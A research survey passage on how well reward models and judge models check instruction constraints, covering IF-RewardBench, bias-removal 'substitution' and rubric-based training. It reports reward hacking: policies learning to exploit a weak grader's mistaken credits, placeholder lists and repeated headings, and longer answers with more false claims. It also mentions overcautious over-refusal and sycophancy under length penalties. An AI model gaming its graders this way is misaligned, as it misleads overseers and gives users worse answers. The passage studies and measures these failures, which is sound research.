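
### How IF-RewardBench controls for quality

IF-RewardBench gives the most detailed evidence on pairs of similar quality. It has 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, which average 5.4 constraints each. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 belong to longer conversations, and 247 include a system prompt. The constraints cover tone, content and social situation as well as features a program can count.

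Sixteen language models wrote the responses, but all the responses to any one instruction came from the same model. This keeps writing quality and style fairly similar within each comparison. The source benchmark's programs checked whether responses met the constraints, where such programs existed. Otherwise, two people judged each response against each constraint, and a third resolved disagreements.

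Wen and colleagues then ranked responses by the same rule as POLPO, placing one above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Annotators removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style, format or writing quality, or in which the lower-ranked response was better in these respects, and kept 71.2% of the pairs. Length is also balanced, since the higher-ranked response is the longer one in 49.35% of pairs. IF-RewardBench therefore tests reward models with quality roughly equal and leaves out pairs in which quality and adherence favor different responses.

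### What the rankings show

The benchmark measures rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order and 0 when the order is random. If no scores tie, a correlation of $\tau$ means that the fraction of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

General language models ranked the responses either by checking each response against every constraint on a supplied list and scoring it by the share it met, or by comparing whole responses in pairs without the list. Dedicated reward models could only judge whole responses.

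| Model | Grading each constraint | Judging whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.755 | |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | | 0.133 |
| RRM-32B, a reward model that reasons in writing | | 0.072 |

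The best dedicated reward model, the Skywork model, scored 0.133, which means it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.609, but that comparison is unfair because it had the list of constraints. Gemini-3-Flash still scored much higher than the Skywork model without the list, at 0.513. However, the general models had another advantage, because they were instructed to put instruction following first.

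Grading constraints one at a time raised the average correlation of every general model tested both ways, and weaker models tended to gain more. Wen and colleagues suggest that judges struggle to find the constraints in a complex prompt, and the results by type of instruction support this. On single requests, the list of constraints made almost no difference for GPT-5-mini (0.523 with it and 0.521 without), and Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without it. Most of these models' gains came from conversations and system prompts, where a constraint may be far from the latest request.

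About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts come from a benchmark in which the developer's rules often conflict with the user's request, and the correct response follows the developer. Most judges tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user. The Skywork model's correlation on these instructions was −0.489, much worse than guessing. If the share is exactly a fifth, its correlation on the other system-prompt instructions would be about 0.17, close to its 0.153 on single requests. Favoring the user over the developer therefore explains its very low overall score on system prompts (0.039), but not its poor performance elsewhere.

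In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later improved a general model's rankings without supplying the list for each prompt. They gave the model a written evaluation procedure and a library of resources, such as checklists and programs, to consult when needed. Qwen3.5-27B's correlation for whole responses rose from 0.411 to 0.524, slightly above Gemini-3-Flash's. The paper copies the reward models' scores from IF-RewardBench, so its comparison does not show whether newer scalar models have improved.

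### Which violations judges miss

A judge that grades a single named constraint does not have to weigh adherence against anything else. If it makes a mistake, it has misread the constraint or the response, possibly because the response's polish influenced the verdict.

Wen and colleagues measured these verdicts with F1 scores, calculated separately for constraints the responses met and those they broke. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.909 on met constraints and 0.681 on broken ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.882 and 0.496, and Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.840 and 0.251. High scores on met constraints are easy to get because responses met 74.6% of all constraints. A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.85 on met constraints and 0 on broken ones. Human annotators scored 0.744 on broken constraints, so some of the verdicts are debatable.

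Judges did best on numerical and format constraints. They did worst on style and on constraints that depend on a social situation, where they were also furthest behind people. Constraints that apply in sequence or only under some condition were harder than simple ones. Accuracy also tended to fall when prompts had more constraints and when stronger language models wrote the responses, probably because stronger models' violations are subtler.

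Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in later judges using *MCJudgeBench*, a benchmark of 653 constraints on 141 responses from a small language model. People labeled each constraint as met, partly met or broken. One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Both sentences are grammatical, but the second uses the letter "e".

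People labeled 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 85.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.8%. The judges still distinguished between labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 score, averaged equally over the three labels, was 0.637, about twice what a judge that always answered "met" would score. But judges often marked partly met constraints as fully met.

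Their verdicts also varied from run to run. When GPT-5.2 graded the same responses five times with reasoning on, at least one verdict differed for 14.7% of constraints, compared with 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In IF-RewardBench, a majority vote over five samples raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, but seven or nine samples brought no further gain.

*SEQUOR* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. For each of 500 constraints, it had language models write one answer that deliberately satisfied the constraint and one that deliberately violated it. All four judges were better at recognizing violations than compliance. The deliberate violations were probably blatant, whereas most violations in IF-RewardBench are failed attempts to comply. Judges can evidently detect blatant violations and still miss the subtler ones that a policy produces in training.

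### A taste for polish or a missed violation

A low score is harder to interpret for scalar reward models because they give no verdicts on individual constraints. Wen and colleagues ran the same models on several benchmarks, and comparing the results helps somewhat. The table shows accuracy in percent, except in the last row, which shows Kendall's correlation for whole responses.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4.6 | Gemini-3-Flash |
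|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 50 | 88.1 | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| RewardBench 2, precise constraints | 25 | 64.4 | 51.3 | 79.4 |
| IFBench for reward models | 50 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 80.2 |
| IF-RewardBench | 0 | 0.133 | 0.270 | 0.513 |

The Skywork model does worst on IF-RewardBench, where quality is roughly equal. On LLMBar, where the wrong response is usually the more appealing one, it does as well as Gemini-3-Flash. This suggests that a bias toward polished responses isn't its main fault, and its RM-Bench scores support the same conclusion. According to figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), its accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 86.5% when style favors the incorrect response, while an earlier Skywork model of the same size falls from 74.2% to 49.3%.

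The comparison is not conclusive, because the benchmarks differ in more than how polished the responses are. In most of LLMBar's misleading pairs, the wrong response answers a different request, an error the best reward models now recognize easily. IF-RewardBench mostly tests constraints. LLMBar has also been public since 2023, so developers have had time to adapt their training data to pairs like these. The safest reading is that style no longer explains most of this model's errors, and that small constraint violations now cause more of them than off-topic answers do.

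Even pairs of roughly equal quality leave two explanations open. The Skywork model's correlation of 0.133 is what a model would get if it detected 13% of violations and guessed on the other pairs. But it is also what a model would get if it detected every violation and gave it little weight. No two responses are identical apart from the violation, and their other differences also move the reward. Suppose adherence adds $a$ to the compliant response's lead, and the other differences add a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The share of correctly ordered pairs is then

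$$A = \Phi(a/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 57% implies that $a$ is about a sixth of $s$. The violation could register every time and still rarely decide the ranking.

Removing the constraint from the prompt would help to distinguish these cases. Let $x$ be the prompt without the constraint and $x_c$ the prompt with it. For a compliant response $y_1$ and a violating response $y_2$, the effect of the constraint on the reward gap is

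$$D = \big[r(x_c,y_1) - r(x_c,y_2)\big] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big].$$

Anything that depends only on the response or only on the prompt cancels out of $D$. In the crossed example, the plain answer would score 2.0 below the polished one without the two-sentence limit. Adding the limit narrows the gap to 1.5 for the reward model that gives it too little weight, so $D$ is 0.5. The gap stays at 2.0 for the model that never detects the violation, so $D$ is zero. If polish hides the violation, $D$ would shrink when the measurement is repeated with a more polished version of the violating response.

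Cai and colleagues came close to this test by changing the word limit while keeping the same pair of responses. Their ordinary reward models made little use of the limit, but similar networks learned to follow it when trained on added comparisons.

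## Does the separation survive when a policy is trained on it?

A reward model could pass the crossed test on a fixed set of responses and still fail once a policy trains on its scores. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly by mistake. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that wrongly earns it 3 extra points, all other responses score the same, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy under the drift penalty multiplies the odds of the flawed response by $e^{3/0.5}$, or about 403, so its share rises from 0.1% to 29%. A test set of 1,000 responses would contain about one example of the flaw, too few to affect overall accuracy.

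### Removing one bias at a time

Lamparth and colleagues study this problem for methods that subtract a known bias from the reward. In one kind of failure, which they call reward bias substitution, the policy stops exploiting the bias that developers removed and exploits a related one instead.

Their model of a removal starts with a fixed collection of scored responses and a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, such as length and expressed confidence. A linear fit of the rewards to these features gives each one a coefficient $\gamma_i$. Removing feature $i$ means subtracting its fitted contribution:

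$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Refitting on the same collection now gives a coefficient of zero for feature $i$ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so a check on that collection is bound to succeed. But a policy trained on $r'$ writes new responses, in which the features may occur together differently.

They classify the outcome by comparing a policy trained on $r$ with one trained on $r'$. The true reward in the table is the quality developers actually want.

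| True reward after removal | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the preference data used for fitting. For example, a length correction fitted to human preferences may succeed where one fitted to a judge model's preferences fails.

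Under this definition, any change in another unwanted feature counts as contamination, even a decrease. A removal that reduced both length and flattery would count as contaminated, although most developers would be pleased with it.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed collection of responses. This holds for every score one could compute from it, even knowing the true reward of each response.

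In a version of their example, accuracy is the true reward, and length and confidence are unwanted features. All three are standardized, and the learned reward is their sum. They are uncorrelated in the test collection, so removing length leaves confidence plus accuracy. The table shows what happens to four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and accuracy in their responses. The traits are normally distributed, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, and $\beta$ is 1.

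| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

When a policy's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, a reward for length holds confidence down, and removing that reward lets it rise. When its longer answers tend to be more accurate, a reward for length also raises accuracy, and removal takes that benefit away. The test collection and both versions of the reward are the same in all four rows, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the rows. (In the published proof, confidence would fall instead of rising. Reversing the sign of one correlation doesn't affect the argument.)

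Removal can also change the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward affects the best policy in the same way as doubling $\beta$ but leaves all rankings unchanged, so ranking accuracy doesn't reflect this effect either.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. Fixed tests do have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), in which researchers trained policies against ten reward models of varying quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's RewardBench accuracy and the resulting policy's performance, as scored by other reward models, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

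The proof also requires the test collection to differ from what the starting policy writes. If the test responses come from that policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to predict how the trained policy will behave. The prediction is unreliable when training favors responses that are rare in the sample, as in the example of the flaw that affects one response in 1,000.

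A second theorem states that measuring the two trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use only those measurements. The theorem is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe the true reward directly, and developers can check only the features they have thought to list.

When the true reward falls, the researchers recommend training again with only part of the feature's contribution removed. If some partial removal beats the original reward, the correction was too strong; otherwise, the feature carried real information about quality.

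### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also tested for substitution in an ordinary training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response. They ran each setting for 600 steps with each of four random seeds.

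They measured confidence by having the policies write free-form answers to 1,000 trivia questions and state the probability that each answer was right. All figures except length are percentages.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Accuracy, free-form trivia | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
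| Average stated confidence | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |

Training without the penalty did not change any of these measures much, so the penalty caused the damage. Someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the heavier penalty worked.

The evidence for the loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence for the substitution. With the heavier penalty, free-form accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by only 4, so the policy overstated its accuracy by 43 points, compared with 24 without the penalty. Most of that increase came from additional wrong answers. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the heavier penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

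The researchers argue that a policy under pressure to be brief drops hedges first because they take up words and reward models already score them lower. This is plausible, given the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues measured. But the researchers did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident responses, or whether the penalty led the policy to refuse more questions. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

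Other evidence suggests that the side effects of a penalty are hard to predict. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, describes policies that became too cautious and refused too often under the same kind of length penalty. Sycophancy, however, showed no clear increase under a length penalty. When a user objected, the policy abandoned 58% of its correct answers without the penalty and 60% with the heavier one, a difference well within the noise. An increase might have been expected because Lamparth and colleagues found, in 14,375 responses from eight language models, that responses siding with a user who was at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

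None of these measures covers instruction adherence, which a penalty on every long response could also harm.

### Retesting published corrections

The researchers retested two published length corrections on five reward models with best-of-n sampling. One of them, Huang and colleagues' length calibration, cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three reward models that had favored longer responses to a prompt favored shorter ones after calibration.

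Calibration probably mistakes differences between prompts, in typical length and typical reward, for a length bonus.

The effect on the chosen responses was small and mixed. In length-adjusted comparisons with the original choices, the calibrated choices won slightly less than half the time for two reward models (48.2% and 48.7%) and slightly more than half for two others. On school mathematics problems, calibration lowered one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' correction, which deletes a direction inside the network, did better, improving the AlpacaEval choices for four of the five reward models but reducing the win rate to 46.2% for the fifth.

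Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. They count five, partly based on their own retests, in which the true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others report that policies improved but don't report how other unwanted features changed. The remaining 13 don't measure the change in a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured how much confidence trained policies expressed in their responses.

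None of the works provides enough evidence to show that its method succeeded, though many may have. The standard is strict, and even a study that met it could rule out substitution only among the features it measured.

### Training against a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways rubrics can fail, even though each criterion states what the grader should check. The grader may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

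The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One model graded the responses during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later graded responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the grader. The panel also compared responses without a rubric, which could reveal what the rubric had left out.

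Before training, the researchers measured how often each candidate grader agreed with the panel on responses from the starting policy. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, agreed on 92% of each.

They then tracked the criteria for which a policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these credits that all three panel members reject. Because the rate counts only unanimous rejections, it probably understates exploitation.

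| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader's agreement on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of this. Before training, the grader wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria, but by the end of training about two-thirds of the new credits were wrong. The policy had learned to produce the kinds of response that the grader misjudged. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

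The two graders made similar kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it covered the right topic but not the specific point. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the errors.

### What the rubric left out

A stronger grader did not solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the starting policy's response on 78.4%. The table shows how the panel's ratings changed on scales from 1 to 7.

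| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The fall in conciseness may have lowered the overall rating, but the trained policy's responses also contained more false claims. In science, the panel's ratings fell less with the strong grader, though the panel still preferred the starting policy more often than not.

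Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, and a direct test would change the weights and train again.

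These rubrics were supposed to state what each prompt required, but the policy raised its score partly by writing longer answers with more claims, because the criteria themselves again favored detail. Yoon and colleagues found that training on constraint checks alone made answers shorter, but in both cases the policy neglected what the reward left out.

Adding criteria for known failures can help. He et al. used such criteria to stop a policy from praising its own compliance. But it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than to list every way it could go wrong.

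Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect when training has stopped helping without using a panel. They give the policy the rubric, sample its responses, and compute how likely those responses would be without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the difference in average log-probability per token between the two conditions. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising long after both had peaked.

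However, the gap doesn't measure what a rubric omits. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of medical training, even though the panel preferred the starting policy when judging without the rubric.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same divergence in *Rubric Dropout* and tested a simple remedy. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policies on separate benchmarks and graded the responses with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much.

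In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the score given by Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap between the graders widened from 29 to 44 points. A constant difference in strictness could not make one score fall while the other rose. The late responses seem to exploit the grading, with repeated headings and placeholder lists that add little content, although Claude's errors might also have changed as the responses changed.

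Rubric Dropout removes a random fraction $f$ of each rubric's criteria at every training step, but always keeps at least three. With $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, $v_k$ for the grader's verdict, and $m_k$ equal to 1 if the criterion stays and 0 if not, the reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

All responses to a prompt share the same draw. Otherwise GRPO would compare responses graded on different criteria.

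Dropout adds noise to a response's advantage without changing its average, apart from a change of scale that GRPO cancels. Suppose one response leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.25 on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The policy should therefore learn less reliably from a response that does well on only one criterion, such as one that uses a fixed template to look well organized. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

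The table gives Claude's average score late in training, over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Policy size | Medical: no dropout | Medical: 30% | Medical: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

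Dropout helped in nearly every case and barely lowered the full-rubric reward during training. With the largest policy, the gains were greatest on demanding criteria. At step 600 on the science benchmark, 50% dropout raised the share of criteria met from 41.9% to 55.9% for comparisons, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for examples. In a wider range of medical runs, dropping 60% of criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

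Still, dropout mostly slows the decline. Without it, the largest policy's science score peaked at 67.5% and fell 21.5 points by step 600. With 50% dropout, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. Stopping either run near its peak would have helped more than adding dropout, but the developer would have needed a reliable signal of when to stop. The differences between settings are uncertain because each result comes from one training run.

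Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut when the other is removed. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. This improved Claude's score further in both domains and at all three sizes. A different method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most, scored lower than ordinary training on the medical benchmark (27.0% against 28.2%).

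Dropout may have a drawback for instruction adherence that these medical and science experiments don't test. A rubric usually covers a two-sentence limit with a single criterion. At 50% dropout, that criterion would be absent about half the time, and a five-paragraph answer could then earn the highest reward. A developer could avoid this by keeping hard constraints in every draw and dropping only the other criteria. Dropout also cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

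### A test for each remedy

The same basic experiment can test every remedy. Researchers would train one policy on the original reward and another on the modified reward, repeat this with a second starting policy, and score new responses from all the trained policies. They would measure adherence with a checker that had no part in the reward, and separately rate answer quality and features that the remedy did not target. The crossed test is also worth repeating with the trained policies' responses.

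| Remedy | Claim | Result that would refute it | What to measure after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-aware training | The reward depends on what the prompt asks | The policy writes much the same answer when the prompt reverses a requirement | Adherence to paired prompts, such as "In two sentences" and "In detail" |
| Bias removal | Removing a surface feature leaves adherence and quality intact | The feature declines, but accuracy or adherence falls or another bias grows | Accuracy, obedience to length and format requests, confidence, sycophancy |
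| Attribute heads | More weight on the instruction-following head improves adherence | More weight brings longer or more polished responses that break as many constraints | Adherence, length and quality at several weights |
| Rubrics | A higher rubric score means a better response | The training score rises while a stronger grader's score, or a rating without the rubric, falls | Both of those scores, factual errors, relevance, length |
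| Criterion as input | The stated criterion determines what the policy learns | Policies trained under different criteria behave alike | Adherence and style under opposing criteria, and on unfamiliar constraints |
| Combined rewards | A policy can gain adherence without losing quality | One improves only at the expense of the other | Adherence and quality, scored separately on the same responses |

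Rubrics have been tested most fully, and they produced the refuting result in both medicine and science. Checklists for following instructions have a better record. Viswanathan and colleagues' policy improved on both constraints and general requests, but it trained on a fixed set of response pairs and so had less opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes. The length-penalty experiment produced a refuting result for one simple method of bias removal, but it did not measure adherence. Combined rewards have partly passed the test. Guo and colleagues' policy followed more constraints with no loss of general ability, while the policy Yoon and colleagues trained with CALIF kept its answer quality but gained less on constraints.

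The evidence on the other three remedies is thinner. Mao and colleagues measured win rates after best-of-n selection, and Wang, Brahman and colleagues measured IFEval accuracy after training with FLIP, but neither result shows what a policy does when a prompt reverses a requirement. Cai and colleagues' policies obeyed word limits and still wrote good answers, so the separation survived for one kind of constraint in the user's prompt. These experiments don't include a comparison of policies trained under opposing developer principles. They also lack a test of attribute heads, which would raise the weight on ArmoRM's instruction-following head and use an independent checker to count how many constraints the trained policy breaks.
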